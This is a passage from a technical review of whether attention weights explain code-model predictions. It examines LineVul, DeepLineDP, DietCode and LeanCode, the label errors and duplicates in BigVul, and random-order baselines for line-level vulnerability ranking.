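Experiments that remove a token can either let the model recompute its attention on the altered input or hold the original attention fixed. If `strcpy` is removed and attention is recomputed, the model may use the same evidence from elsewhere in the function. Holding attention fixed measures only the loss of the content that `strcpy` supplied. A token can therefore matter a great deal in one version of the test and very little in the other.

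Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax in four language models. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24% where they measured it. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. A larger Llama model got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds.

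Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention mostly describes a computation that happens elsewhere. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested whether extra attention improves predictions. Extra attention could help some predictions and harm others, leaving the average unchanged even though the weights affect both. If the harm to the larger Llama model holds up, it would also mean that attention influences the output.

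Learned coefficients can make attention about as accurate as repeated deletion. However, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* notes that attention without them had attributed some language models' answers accurately and others' very inaccurately. Anyone using plain attention on a new model therefore has to test it on that model first. None of these experiments involved a network that classifies code, or the first-layer sums that LineVul uses.

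### Why use attention when other methods exist?

By 2020, researchers had proposed several ways to make attention weights more faithful. Bastings and Filippova questioned the need for these when a developer wants to know which input tokens mattered for a prediction, since gradients, relevance propagation and deletion are designed for that purpose. They found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

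The usual answer is that attention takes less computation, because a gradient also needs a backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and a single backward pass is very efficient. This is convincing for a model as small as LineVul, and if integrated gradients needs too many passes, a developer could use gradient times input instead.

Saving computation is a better reason to use attention when large models produce long outputs, because a user may want an explanation for every sentence. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) predicts how much a model's reasoning would change if the model could not attend to a region of an image. The method averages the attention to that region separately for each head, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer. A trained estimator then turns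 these numbers into a prediction. Collecting them adds almost no computation to generating the text. Like the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, this one uses attention to predict the effects of an intervention and does not treat the weights alone as the explanation.

Another answer is that the alternatives also have faults. Bastings and Filippova concede that some attribution methods are unreliable and that a list of token scores can never fully explain a deep network. But the second limitation is no reason to prefer attention weights, which are also a list of token scores.

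A user may also want attention weights for something other than explaining a prediction. Bastings and Filippova mention a study by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained with human supervision helped people complete a task faster. Similarly, the best defence of LineVul is that its ranking helps a developer find the flaw, whether or not it explains the prediction.

### Whether attention explanations help people

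An explanation might still help people understand a model even if it isn't perfectly faithful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. They divided the participants into nine groups and showed everyone a network's classifications of bird photographs. Eight of the groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. Participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

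The five groups that saw heat maps did no better than the group that saw no explanation. Two other methods helped significantly. One scores the importance of concepts such as stripes, and the other shows what change to the image would have led to a different answer. People rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the usefulness of the three methods without heat maps between 6.1 and 7.4.

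Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any map that highlights important parts of an image. None of their heat maps showed attention weights, because the network, VGG-16, has no attention layers. Their methods included layer-wise relevance propagation and averaged gradients, which belong to the families that Bastings and Filippova recommend over attention. If the result applies to code, it suggests that highlighting lines may not help developers predict a detector's mistakes, whichever method is used to score the lines.

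Pruthi and colleagues did use attention weights, in a much smaller study with three graduate students. The students saw biographies with words highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction of physician or surgeon. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention and for none when they came from manipulated attention, although the manipulated model relied on gender too. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they showed what drove the predictions, slightly below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones.

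## Attention as explanation in other software engineering tasks

Several tools for source code besides LineVul use attention weights. Some also use them to locate defective lines, and others use them to shorten programs before a model processes them. Researchers have also compared attention with program syntax to study what a model has learned about code. Each use requires a high weight to mean something different, so evidence for one may not support another.

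### Two levels of attention in DeepLineDP

Defect prediction covers bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, and often starts from whole files. DeepLineDP predicts whether a Java file is defective and uses attention weights to pick out suspicious lines. Its published code, *Supplementary Materials for "DeepLineDP"*, defines a network that works in five steps:

1. A recurrent layer reads the tokens of each line in both directions and produces a hidden state for each token.
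2. An attention layer gives each token a weight, and the weighted sum of the hidden states becomes the line's vector.
3. A second recurrent layer reads the line vectors in both directions.
4. A second attention layer gives each line a weight, and the weighted sum becomes the file's vector.
5. A classifier turns the file's vector into the probability that the file is defective.

If $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ on line $\ell$, the token's weight is

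$$a_t=\frac{\exp\big(u^{T}\tanh(Wh_t+b)\big)}{\sum_{r\in\ell}\exp\big(u^{T}\tanh(Wh_r+b)\big)}$$

The network learns $W$, $b$ and $u$ and uses the same values for every token. Unlike self-attention, this mechanism gives each token a single weight, as in the text classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested. They suspected that recurrent layers make attention weights a poor measure of a word's importance. That concern applies at both levels here, because each attention layer follows a recurrent layer.

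The sum in the denominator covers a single line, so a token's weight is its share of that line, not of the file. If one token has a weight of 0.7 on a line with a weight of 0.05, and another has 0.2 on a line with a weight of 0.4, multiplying the two levels gives 0.035 and 0.08. The second token then counts for more than twice as much as the first, although its own weight is less than a third as large. DeepLineDP's documentation describes an output with an attention score for each token but no weight for each line. Ranking lines by token weights alone would leave out the part of the network that compares lines.

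### Training on lines instead of files

Mahbub and Rahman (2023), in *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers*, doubt that this kind of attention can find defects. The network learns its weights to label whole files, but only about 3% of the lines in a codebase are defective, so the weights may miss the code around a defect. Their predictor, Bugsplorer, learns from line labels. One transformer turns the tokens of each line into a vector, and a second combines information across up to 512 lines. A classifier then estimates each line's probability of being defective.

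Mahbub and Rahman also trained the network on file labels, changing only its output layer, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the architecture. They tested both versions and DeepLineDP on two datasets. Defectors has 213,419 Python files from 24 projects, and LineDP has 32 releases of nine Java projects. The table gives the share of all defective lines that are among the 20% of lines with the highest scores. A random order would put 20% of them there.

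| Predictor | Training labels | Defectors, random split | Defectors, split by time | LineDP, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugsplorer | Lines | 69.0% | 75.4% | 98.5% |
| Bugsplorer's network | Files | 32.0% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| DeepLineDP | Files | 32.4% | 28.1% | 22.4% |

Training on line labels roughly doubles the share on Defectors and nearly quadruples it on LineDP, where both predictors trained on files do little better than chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to DeepLineDP, because its code trains a separate model on the oldest release of each project, whereas Mahbub and Rahman seem to have trained on 14 early releases together.

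Poor line rankings do not show that the attention was unfaithful. A predictor trained on files might rely on something that makes a file likely to contain bugs, such as a library the file uses, and faithful weights would then fall on harmless lines. The predictor might also be bad at recognising defective files, in which case no explanation of its predictions would lead to the defects. Mahbub and Rahman report only line-level results, so we can't tell which of these happened.

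Recognising lines from earlier releases cannot explain most of Bugsplorer's 98.5%. Successive releases of a project share much of their code, so a network trained on line labels could recognise lines it has already seen. But when Mahbub and Rahman trained Bugsplorer on other projects, it still found 87.1% of the defective lines in the top fifth. Its mistakes suggest that it relies partly on surface features. Of 100 harmless lines that it flagged, 52 came from cases with comments of three or more lines, often containing text that looks like code.

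Bugsplorer consists largely of attention layers, but it scores lines using its classifier's output, not attention weights. Its success is therefore no evidence that attention weights explain predictions. It does show that, when line labels are available, a model can be trained to predict defective lines directly, without relying on the attention weights of a file-level model. Across 32 releases of nine projects, Bugsplorer generally outperformed seven other recent predictors, except in the number of false alarms before the first defective line. No predictor was best on every measure, and the ranking changed when the predictors were tested on new projects instead of new releases.

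*Boosting Code line level Defect Prediction with Spectrum Information and Causality Analysis* (2025) also learns from lines, using the labels of past defective lines to estimate how much each token contributes to defects. It then analyses whether the relationship is causal. Its method significantly outperformed earlier methods on 142 releases of 19 projects.

### Ranking lines by their size

A much simpler method provides a baseline for judging the results of line-level predictors. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Code-line-level Bugginess Identification*, examined buggy lines by hand and noticed that they tended to be long and to contain many function calls. Many also belonged to control structures such as `if`, `for` and `while`. Their method, GLANCE, first uses a simple classifier to select files that are likely to be defective, then ranks the lines in them by size, function calls and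 control structures. The ranking step uses no neural network and needs no training.

Guo and colleagues tested GLANCE on 142 releases of 19 projects. On eight performance measures, it did about as well as existing methods or better. Those methods included language models that flag unusual code, the static analysers PMD and CheckStyle, and LineDP, which shares its name with the dataset. LineDP explains a file-level predictor with LIME, a technique that alters an input many times and observes how the output changes. GLANCE still raised many false alarms, and Guo and colleagues recommend it mainly as a baseline that new methods should beat.

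GLANCE comes in three versions, which use different classifiers to select files but rank lines by the same kinds of features. The ranking therefore cannot explain why a particular classifier selected a file, yet it finds defective lines about as well as methods that try to explain a classifier. Good localisation does not require faithfulness, so a high score for finding defective lines is weak evidence that an attention ranking reflects what the model relied on.

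It also makes it more likely that some of LineVul's accuracy comes from its preference for long lines. `save_name` has no control structures, so GLANCE would rank its lines only by size and function calls. It would probably put the harmless `memcpy` on line 5 first, as LineVul would if attention were spread evenly. But GLANCE's results are for bugs in whole files, not vulnerabilities in C functions, so they don't show how well it would do on LineVul's task.

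### Removing code that receives little attention

The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so processing long programs takes a lot of computation. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang et al., 2022) proposes DietCode, which shortens a program by removing the parts that receive little attention from CodeBERT, the model that LineVul fine-tunes. This saves computation if the model works as well on what remains.

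DietCode first needs a score for every token. Zhang and colleagues ran the pre-trained CodeBERT on more than 100,000 Java functions and averaged the attention that each token received over all layers and heads. They then averaged over every occurrence of the same token, which gave them a dictionary with one fixed score per token. The highest score was 0.0294, for `boolean`, and the lowest was 0.00005, for `coverage`. (They also name `private`, at 0.0115, as the highest-scoring Java keyword, although `boolean` is a keyword too.)

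The score of a statement $S$ is a weighted average of the scores $a(t)$ of its tokens:

$$a(S)=\sum_{t\in S}w(t)\,a(t),\qquad w(t)=\frac{e^{a(t)}}{\sum_{r\in S}e^{a(r)}}$$

Zhang and colleagues added the weights $w(t)$ to reduce the influence of unimportant tokens, but the scores are so small that the formula, as written, gives almost the same result as a plain average. The exponentials of the highest and lowest scores are 1.030 and 1.000, so even these two tokens' weights would differ by only about 3%.

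DietCode then solves a knapsack problem to find the set of statements with the highest total score that fits within a given number of tokens. Afterwards, it removes single tokens if necessary. Average scores for different types of Java statement range only from 0.0023 for `case` statements to 0.0041 for method signatures, so several short statements will usually have a higher total score than one long one. In `save_name`, lines 3, 4 and 6 have 22 tokens in total. If all statements had similar scores and the limit were 22 tokens, DietCode would keep these three lines and drop line 5, which has 18 tokens. LineVul would tend to rank line 5 highest because it adds up token scores.

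Zhang and colleagues also found that `while`, `for` and `case` statements received relatively little attention. Ranking lines by average attention would therefore lower some of the lines that GLANCE moves up as likely to contain bugs. CodeBERT had not yet been trained on defects, so there is no reason to expect its attention to pick them out, and fine-tuning might change the pattern.

"Diet Code Is Healthy: Simplifying Programs for Pre-trained Models of Code" reports that DietCode did about as well as CodeBERT at code search and summarisation, with 40% less computation in fine-tuning and testing. Because fine-tuning also used shortened programs, the model could adapt to them. The result shows that the remaining code contains enough information for these tasks, but not that a model trained on complete programs had ignored the parts that DietCode removes.

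### Attention from the token that the classifier reads

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LEANCODE*, object to DietCode's averaging because the attention a token receives varies widely between contexts, so a single average describes few of its occurrences well. Their second objection is that the average covers the attention between all pairs of tokens, although a classifier built on CodeBERT uses only the final vector of the start token. A token may receive a lot of attention from other tokens without contributing much to that vector.

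Their method, LeanCode, changes both steps. For classification, it takes only the attention that the start token gives to each token in the last layer. It then averages these weights separately for each type of statement:

$$\mu_t^c=\frac{1}{n_t^c}\sum_{k=1}^{n_t^c}s_{t,k}$$

Here $s_{t,k}$ is the start token's attention to the $k$-th occurrence of token $t$ in statements of type $c$, and $n_t^c$ is the number of such occurrences. Suppose `name` receives an average attention of 0.30 in method signatures and 0.02 in conditions, and is equally common in both. A single average would be 0.16, which matches neither statement type, whereas LeanCode keeps the two averages separate. For a model that writes summaries, LeanCode uses the largest attention weight that any generated word gives to a code token.

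Sorting by statement type doesn't remove all the variation in attention. Wang and colleagues report that the variance of the summarising model's attention falls for 20 of 21 statement types, for example from 15.84 to 5.97 for `if` conditions, but rises from 18.21 to 30.92 for method signatures. Signatures also receive the most attention on average, so LeanCode's highest scores are its least precise.

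Wang and colleagues tested the methods on code search, in which the network predicts whether a function matches a description. They trained CodeBERT on complete functions, removed 10% to 50% of the tokens from the test functions, and measured the mean reciprocal rank of the correct function. They also tested SlimCode, which removes tokens by hand-written rules and uses no attention.

| Tokens removed | DietCode | SlimCode | LeanCode |
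|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| 10% | 0.663 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| 20% | 0.598 | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| 30% | 0.529 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| 40% | 0.502 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.594 | 0.688 |

Removing half of the tokens lowers the score by 41% with DietCode and 5% with LeanCode. DietCode does much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, probably in part because this CodeBERT had not learned to work with shortened code.

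That makes the experiment more informative about attention as an explanation. It resembles the faithfulness tests that mask the lowest-ranked parts of an image first, in which the model should lose little accuracy if the ranking is good. LeanCode's scores pass this test well, but DietCode's do not. The small gains at 10% come instead from CodeBERT's 512-token input limit, since removing some tokens makes room for later ones that would otherwise be cut off.

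But the test has gaps. DietCode removes whole statements before it removes single tokens, so its scores may not be the only reason for its poor result. Wang and colleagues also changed the source of the attention and the averaging at the same time, so it's hard to tell which change mattered more. Their tables have no results for removing tokens at random, so we don't know whether DietCode's ranking is better than chance. And they measured how well the model performed, not whether each prediction stayed the same.

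The results are still relevant to LineVul, which has the same layout as this classifier but, like DietCode, sums the attention from all tokens. LineVul computes its weights separately for each function, but if they come from the first layer, as seems likely, `strcpy` would still have a similar score in many functions, much as it would in DietCode's dictionary.

LineVul could easily use the start token's last-layer attention instead of its sum. Wang and colleagues chose not to compute this attention separately for each test function because the prediction is nearly finished by the time the network produces it, so shortening the code would save nothing. This problem doesn't affect LineVul, which ranks lines after making its prediction. But LeanCode's success with averages does not guarantee that the weights would be faithful for a single function. A score for `strcpy` averaged over all function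 calls is the same whether or not the program checks the length first, so the experiment did not test whether attention can distinguish those cases.

LeanCode did best on summaries too. With half of the tokens removed, CodeBERT's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 18.25 to 16.24 with LeanCode, 15.28 with SlimCode and 14.23 with DietCode. The choice of method mattered much less for GPT-4o, a larger model that received the shortened code in a prompt. Its precision in code search was 0.82 on complete functions and between 0.76 and 0.81 with half of the tokens removed, depending on the method. A ranking of tokens by their importance to one model may therefore be a poor guide to their importance to another.

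Other tools check each cut by running the model. Wang and colleagues describe SIVAND, which splits a program into fragments and runs the model on them. It keeps dividing any fragment on which the model still performs well enough, until it reaches the smallest such fragment. This takes many runs, but it directly measures what the model needs in that program, whereas DietCode and LeanCode estimate it from attention.

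### Attention and syntax

Some researchers study attention to find out what a model has learned about code in general. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that attention in transformers can capture high-level structures in source code. In the same line of work, Saad and Sharma compared CodeBERT's attention with syntax trees. Zhang and colleagues, however, inferred from the low attention on `while`, `for` and `case` statements that CodeBERT has a limited ability to learn structure.

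These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention a token receives in total, while a comparison with a syntax tree depends on which tokens attend to which. Suppose a line has four tokens, and the tree groups A with B and C with D. In one head, A and B give all their attention to each other, and so do C and D. In another, A is paired with C and B with D. Every token receives a total of 1 in both heads, but only the first head matches the tree. DietCode and LineVul, which use only the totals, would give the tokens the same scores in both cases.

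Attention can also match syntax without explaining a prediction. In safe and vulnerable functions alike, a head might link every function name to its arguments, so that `strcpy` attends to `buf` and `name` on line 4 of `save_name`, and `memcpy` attends to its own arguments on line 5. This would show that the network represents which arguments belong to which call, but the detector might never use that information, or might use it without treating either call as a sign of a vulnerability.

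A head that matches syntax poorly can still be relevant. To recognise the overflow, a detector has to connect the copy on line 4 with the size of `buf` on line 3. These tokens belong to separate statements, so a head that connected them would score badly in a test that looks for tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. Switching off the heads that follow syntax and checking whether the detector's predictions change would show whether it relies on them, which comparing their weights with a tree cannot do.

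### Agreement with programmers

SlimCode's rules can be used to compare attention with human judgement. They rank tokens in eight levels of priority, with method signatures at the top and brackets, separators and operators at the bottom. CodeBERT's attention partly matches this ranking, since Zhang and colleagues found that method signatures received more of it than any other type of statement. They suggest this is because signatures describe what a function does as a whole.

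This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also suggest that closing braces and semicolons receive attention because they mark the ends of blocks and statements, and that `if` receives little because CodeBERT treats it as unimportant for understanding a program. If the weights had been reversed, someone could have argued just as easily that `if` matters because it controls what a program does. Attention sinks could also explain the attention on punctuation, regardless of its meaning.

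The deletion experiment shows why agreement with people's judgments of importance is a poor substitute for a test on the model. At every level of removal, CodeBERT performed better when tokens were removed according to SlimCode's rules, which make no use of its weights, than according to DietCode's attention scores. LeanCode's scores did better than the rules once 30% or more of the tokens were removed. Wang and colleagues argue that tokens people consider important may not be important to a model. They also give a simpler reason for SlimCode's decline, which is that it has only eight priority levels, so many tokens are tied and the rules offer no basis for choosing between them.

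The same limit applies to comparing attention with where programmers look when reading code. Close agreement would make the weights more plausible, but programmers look at the code they themselves need, which may not be the code the model used. If a detector had flagged `save_name` because of the harmless `memcpy`, attention weights that matched where a programmer looked would hide the detector's mistake.

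## How line rankings are scored, and how LineVul fares on new projects

How much time LineVul's ranking of lines saves a developer depends on which lines count as vulnerable and how often a random order would do just as well, whether or not attention weights explain the model's predictions. Most of the published evidence comes from one dataset, BigVul, and LineVul did much worse in a test on projects outside that dataset.

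### How BigVul labels lines

BigVul's 188,636 functions come from 348 open-source projects. Among the 10,900 vulnerable functions, the median share of vulnerable lines is 7%. The share is below 2.5% in a quarter of these functions and above 20% in another quarter. Fu and Tantithamthavorn chose BigVul partly because they knew of no other vulnerability dataset with labels for individual lines.

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) describes how those lines were labelled without anyone marking them by hand. BigVul starts from a public database of known vulnerabilities and follows its links to the commit (a recorded set of code changes) that fixed each one. Every function the commit changed counts as vulnerable in its earlier version, and the other functions in the same files count as safe. The ground-truth lines are the ones the fix deleted or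 rewrote.

Suppose a developer fixes `save_name` by replacing the `strcpy` on line 4 with a copy that stops at the end of `buf`. The commit rewrites line 4, so the label is correct. The developer could instead insert a length check before the copy, as in the earlier example. That fix deletes nothing, so the vulnerable version has no line to label. Functions like this may be among those that Kalouptsoglou and colleagues removed because they lacked line information.

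Unrelated edits cause the opposite problem. If the developer also renames `buf` in the same commit, lines 3, 4 and 6 all change, so a ranking counts as a hit even if it puts the harmless `strlen` on line 6 at the top. If the commit also tidies up another function, BigVul labels that function vulnerable too.

### Wrong labels

Croft and colleagues checked 70 of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable, reading each fix, the code around it and the official description of the vulnerability. They judged 54% of the labels correct, even though they counted doubtful cases as correct. The wrong labels had these causes:

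| Cause | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| The commit was not the fix for the reported vulnerability | 46.9% |
| The commit changed this function only to accommodate the fix | 28.1% |
| The change to this function had nothing to do with the fix | 25% |

Many of the misidentified fixes came from Chromium, the browser project that supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower share of correct labels for BigVul, 25%, taken from a study by Chen and colleagues. That figure uses a stricter standard. A function counted as vulnerable only if it contained the flaw itself, whereas Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported vulnerability. The results differ even more on the Devign dataset, where Ding and colleagues found 24% of the labels correct and Croft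 and colleagues found 80%. The error rate therefore depends heavily on what "vulnerable" means, but for BigVul it is high under both standards.

Croft and colleagues also tested LineVul on their 70 functions with the corrected labels, and its precision fell by 50%. BigVul had labelled all 70 vulnerable, so with the original labels every function that LineVul flagged counted as a correct detection. With the corrected labels, only about half did. Since 54% of the sample was really vulnerable, LineVul seems to have flagged mislabelled functions at about the same rate as correctly labelled ones. The sample is small, but we would expect this result from a detector that had learned to recognise functions that BigVul labels vulnerable, whether or not they contain a flaw.

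A function wrongly labelled vulnerable has no vulnerable lines, but a ranking can still score a hit there for a line that the commit edited. Correctly labelled functions can also contain wrongly labelled lines, as the renaming example shows. Neither group checked the labels of individual lines, so nobody knows how many are wrong.

### Duplicates and cleaner data

A detector can classify a test function correctly by memorisation if the training set contains a copy of it. Ding and colleagues found that, in a public split of BigVul that several detectors use, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were identical to training functions apart from spaces and line breaks.

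Copies have little effect on LineVul's function-level score on BigVul. Croft and colleagues used a looser definition that includes near-copies with the same label, and found that 17% of BigVul's functions had at least one. When they removed the copies that the training and test sets shared, LineVul's Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification that runs from −1 to 1, went from 0.830 to 0.829. On D2A, a dataset that consists almost entirely of near-copies, the same step reduced it from 0.774 to 0.141.

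Even after copies are removed, the test functions aren't independent of the training functions. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set. It also puts code from the same projects in both sets, with the same naming habits and layout.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. It merges BigVul with three similar datasets, removes duplicates, and labels a function vulnerable only if it is the sole function that the fix changed or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the single-function rule and 92% of those from the description rule were correct. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions, split by date so that a detector trains on older code and is tested on newer code.

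They then fine-tuned CodeBERT, the network that LineVul is built on, on both datasets:

| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.63 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.04 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.21 |

The score of 0.63 is already far below the 0.91 that Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported for LineVul. The reason is unclear, since both groups fine-tuned the same network on the same dataset. Part of the fall from 0.63 to 0.04 arises because only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, and F1 tends to be lower when the target class is rarer. But flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.05, so the network trained on BigVul did no better than that. Training on PrimeVul helped, though the result is still poor. The labels, the copies and the split by date all changed together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

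This drop affects line rankings because LineVul ranks lines only in functions it flags. Ding and colleagues paired 564 vulnerable test functions with their fixed versions. The BigVul-trained CodeBERT flagged 2.3% of the vulnerable ones, or about 13. If LineVul behaves the same way on new code, developers will seldom get a line ranking for a vulnerable function.

### What a random order would score

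Top-k accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would give. If a function has $n$ lines and $m$ of them are vulnerable, a random order puts at least one vulnerable line among the first $k$ with probability

$$P=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Take a function with 30 lines, 2 of them vulnerable, which is close to BigVul's median of 7%. The two vulnerable lines can occupy 435 different pairs of positions. In 190 of those pairs, both lines fall in the last 20 positions and the top ten contains neither. The Top-10 accuracy of a random order is therefore 1 − 190/435 = 0.56. The same function gives these chance levels for the other measures:

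| Measure | Meaning | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | The first line is vulnerable | 0.07 |
| Top-3 | At least one of the first three lines is vulnerable | 0.19 |
| Top-5 | At least one of the first five lines is vulnerable | 0.31 |
| Top-10 | At least one of the first ten lines is vulnerable | 0.56 |
| Initial false alarms | Harmless lines before the first vulnerable one | 9.3 |
| Mean first rank | Average position of the first vulnerable line | 10.3 |
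| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of 1 divided by that position | 0.21 |
| ROC-AUC | Probability that a vulnerable line outscores a harmless one | 0.5 |

A random order also always succeeds on the one in six vulnerable functions with fewer than ten lines. If all the others were like the 30-line example, a random order would reach a Top-10 accuracy of 0.64 over the whole dataset, compared with LineVul's published 0.65. Real functions vary a great deal, so 0.64 is only an illustration, but it shows that a Top-10 accuracy of 0.65 means little by itself.

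BigVul's statistics give a lower bound on the Top-1 accuracy of a random ranking. That accuracy is the share of a function's lines that are labelled vulnerable, averaged over functions. A quarter of the functions have a share of at least 20%, the next quarter at least 7%, and the next at least 2.5%. Even if the last quarter had none, the average would be at least (20 + 7 + 2.5 + 0)/4 = 7.4%. It could be much higher, because some functions in the top quarter may consist mostly of labelled lines. LineVul's Top-1 accuracy is 10%, which may be only slightly better than chance or even below it. The comparison is inexact because Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested only functions that LineVul had flagged correctly, and those may have a different share of labelled lines.

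The two effort measures cover the whole test set. An analyst reading its lines in random order would have to read 20% of the code to find 20% of the vulnerable lines, and would find 1% of them by reading 1% of the code. With LineVul's ranking, the analyst would have to read only 0.75% of the code to find 20% of the vulnerable lines, and would find 24% of them by reading 1%. But these results also depend on LineVul's function-level predictions. Keeping those predictions and shuffling the lines within each flagged function would still give much better results than random order. This would be a fair baseline, but Fu and Tantithamthavorn did not include it.

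### LineVul and a random order on BigVul

Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, did compare LineVul's ranking with a random order on BigVul functions known to be vulnerable. They took each token's score from the first layer, which agrees with Pintore and colleagues' account of how LineVul works. They also trained two more versions of LineVul, one on code in a uniform layout and one on code that a parser had already split into tokens. The last column gives each version's balanced accuracy at classifying functions, for which chance is 50%:

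| Ranking | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Function-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9% | 46.9% | 57.7% | – |
| LineVul | 40.3% | 62.4% | 69.1% | 93.1% |
| LineVul, uniform layout | 39.8% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 83.6% |
| LineVul, pre-split tokens | 41.4% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 65.2% |

LineVul beats the random order by 11 to 16 percentage points, which is the best evidence that its ranking contains some information about where BigVul's labelled lines are. The test was probably small, since LineVul's percentages all match whole numbers of functions out of 181.

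The random row is also approximate. Imgrund and colleagues derived it from the expected position of the first vulnerable line in each function, and they seem to have counted a function as a hit whenever that position fell within the top k. In the 30-line example the expected position is 10.3, so the function would count as a miss at Top-10, although a random order succeeds 56% of the time. In other functions, this method counts a likely hit as a certain one. The real gap between LineVul and chance could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

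LineVul's original Top-1 accuracy of 10% is well below the 26.9% that ranking lines at random achieves on this test set. The functions in this set must have a much larger share of labelled lines than the ones Fu and Tantithamthavorn used, so comparing Top-k figures across test sets requires the chance level for each.

The three versions of LineVul differ widely in how well they detect vulnerable functions, yet they locate vulnerable lines about equally well. Imgrund and colleagues found this pattern even more clearly in CodeT5+, another pre-trained network, whose three versions had function-level accuracies between 60% and 95% but the same Top-1 accuracy, 38.7%. This fits Pintore and colleagues' finding that LineVul located vulnerable lines in BigVul about as well after training on Devign as after training on BigVul. Equal accuracy makes it less likely that the rankings reflect what each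 detector learned about vulnerabilities, though it doesn't prove that the versions rank lines identically.

Evidence from reformatted test code supports the same conclusion. When Imgrund and colleagues applied four common layout styles, LineVul's function-level accuracy fell from 93% to below 60%, but its Top-5 accuracy fell only to between 63% and 67%, which is still higher than that of the random order.

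Neither Fu and Tantithamthavorn nor Imgrund and colleagues included a ranking by line length, so the number of tokens in each line could explain some or all of LineVul's lead over a random order.

### A test on unseen projects

In *ANVIL*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed LeanCode) tested LineVul on code from projects absent from its training data. Their method, also called ANVIL, hides one line at a time, has a language model fill the gap, and treats the original line as more suspicious the less predictable it was for the model.

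They took PrimeVul functions from projects absent from both BigVul and Devign. This gave them 273 vulnerable functions, with 924 vulnerable and 33,820 harmless lines, and 9,273 safe functions. LineVul had trained on BigVul, and its 512-token limit left it with 455 of the 924 vulnerable lines and an average of 25 lines per function. ANVIL ranked the lines of whole functions. The random rows below use functions of roughly average size:

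| Ranking | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 4.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| Random order, 25 lines, 1 vulnerable | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Random order, 25 lines, 2 vulnerable | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| ANVIL | 11.7% | 31.3% | 41.4% |
| Random order, 127 lines, 3 vulnerable | 2% | 7% | 11% |

The 455 remaining vulnerable lines average about 1.7 per function, and LineVul's results fall between the rows for random rankings with one and two vulnerable lines. The results therefore don't show that LineVul ranked lines better than chance.

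Truncation complicates this because some functions must have lost all their vulnerable lines, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many, or whether they counted those functions as misses. Suppose half the functions had none left and counted as misses, while the others had three each. A random order would then score about 6%, 17% and 25%, again close to LineVul. If Wang and colleagues instead left such functions out, a random order would score twice as high, well above LineVul.

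LineVul's mean first rank is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report 17.6, which they divide by the average of 25 lines to get a normalised rank of 0.71, the worst of the detectors they compared. A random order would average 13 or better if every function still had at least one vulnerable line, so LineVul would be considerably worse than random. But 30% of its functions have a vulnerable line in the first five places. For the mean to reach 17.6, the first vulnerable line in the remaining functions would have to rank 23rd or later on average, which is hardly possible with about 25 lines. Either the average of 25 describes a different set of functions, or functions with no vulnerable line left received a large default rank. The normalised rank is therefore weak evidence against LineVul.

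ANVIL performs far above chance, but this may be partly due to line size too. One of the four parts of its score is the number of nodes in the line's syntax tree, which tends to rise with length and complexity. Wang and colleagues tested each part separately on Magma, a benchmark in which every labelled flaw comes with an input that triggers it. The node count alone had a ROC-AUC of 55.6%, so the vulnerable lines there were somewhat more complex than the harmless ones. This result is the closest thing to a length baseline in any of these studies, although it comes from a different dataset.

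### Pooling lines from different functions

Wang and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC of 49.6% for LineVul, about what random scores would give. They pooled the lines of all functions, vulnerable and safe, and measured how often a vulnerable line had a higher score than a harmless one. Most of these comparisons are between lines from different functions, which LineVul's scores are not suited for.

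Lines in short functions score higher on average, because the attention in every function adds up to the same total, 6,144. Ignoring the part that goes to special tokens, the average line scores 614 in a function of 10 lines and 154 in a function of 40. A vulnerable line that receives three times the average in the longer function would score 461 and rank at or near the top of that function, but in the pooled comparison it would still rank below an average line from the shorter one.

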